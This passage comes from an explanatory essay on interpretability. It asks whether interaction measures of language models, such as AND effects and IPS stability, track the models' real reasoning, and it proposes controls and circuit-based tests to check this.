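Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can reach the same answer through different, unreliable patterns, and that testing only its output would miss this weakness. They support this by reporting that models with higher IPS also change their answers more often. But this correlation would also appear if interactions were only a noisy description of the score, because the answer can't change unless the interaction effects change.

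The other reading is that interactions are a poor guide to the model's reasoning. The invented film review shows how this could happen. Suppose a new template raises the score of the version that keeps only "fails" from −1 to +0.2 and leaves the other seven scores alone, including that of the full review. Four AND effects change:

| Combination | Old effect | New effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
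| fails | −1 | +0.2 | opposite sign |
| never, fails | +2 | +0.8 | different effect |
| fails, impress | −1 | −2.2 | different effect |
| never, fails, impress | +3 | +4.2 | similar effect |

Three of the seven interactions are now unstable, although the model's response has changed on only one masked version of the review, a fragment that no user would enter. The largest Fourier coefficient, the one for "never" and "fails", would fall only from 0.875 to 0.725.

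Small shifts in the model's scores accumulate in high-order AND effects. The arithmetic would therefore make high-order interactions less stable than low-order ones even if the scores barely changed.

Like any fixed background, the template words also contribute to the measured effects. So replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" can change the effect of "lay, eggs" even if the model still relates "lay" to "eggs" in the same way.

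The second reading gets some support from a comparison of *hidden states*, the lists of numbers in a model's last layer from which it calculates the next token. For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the hidden states for complete prompts under different templates had an average cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Its IPS was still 1.56, so its interactions changed considerably even though its hidden states stayed nearly the same. This evidence is not decisive, because two hidden states can be very similar overall and still differ in the few directions that determine the answer.

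Qin and colleagues regard hidden states as too coarse a measure. One of their reasons is that cosine similarity was higher for the fine-tuned model in only about half of the 15 pairs they tested, whereas fine-tuned models were consistently more stable as measured by IPS. This argument works only if fine-tuning makes a model's reasoning more stable. They cite a general consensus that it does, but the IPS results cannot establish this.

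Two controls would help separate the readings. The first is to run the AND-OR procedure twice on the same template with different starting values. If many interactions change in this test too, the change of template is not the cause. The second is to compare the masked scores under two templates before splitting them into effects. If the scores are almost identical but the interactions are not, the instability comes from the decomposition. If the scores differ widely, the model does respond differently to the two templates, at least when the prompts are masked.

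### What tests inside the model could add

To find out which program a model runs, researchers have to examine or change its internal parts. Some look for *circuits*, groups of connected components that together carry out a task. They could use interactions to decide where to look, and circuits to check whether an interaction corresponds to a real step in that program.

The AND formula works for any number that a model produces on each masked input, including the output of an internal component. A test could therefore run as follows:

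1. Choose a prompt with a strong interaction between two words.
2. Calculate the interaction of those words in the output of each attention head and layer, to find where it first appears.
3. Run the full prompt again, but replace the output of one such component with its output from a run where one of the words was masked.
4. Check whether the interaction in the final score shrinks, and whether the effects of the single words change too.

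The last step would distinguish the two programs for the double negative. Disabling the stored phrase removes the +4 for the pair and leaves both single-word effects at −2. Disabling the sign flip for "fails" removes both the pair's effect and the effect of "fails". Finding a component that affects only the pair would be good evidence that the interaction is a separate part of the computation. Failing to find one would be harder to interpret, because a model may spread one step over many components, and others may compensate when one is changed.

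Butler and colleagues did intervene on a model's internal parts in their attention-head experiment. They showed that interactions among heads help predict which heads the model needs to answer history questions. But the experiment used heads instead of words as the units and accuracy instead of the score, so the result again describes which units matter together and not what information the heads exchange. The researchers did not compare interactions among words with a known circuit, and they suggest combining ProxySPEX with research on internal mechanisms as future work.

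Jumelet and Zuidema came close to such a comparison with their artificial languages. They knew which symbols a network had to relate to classify every string correctly, but not how the network did it. Someone could first work out the circuit in a small network of this kind, then check which strong interactions match a component of the circuit and whether any component that matters for the answer has no matching strong interaction.
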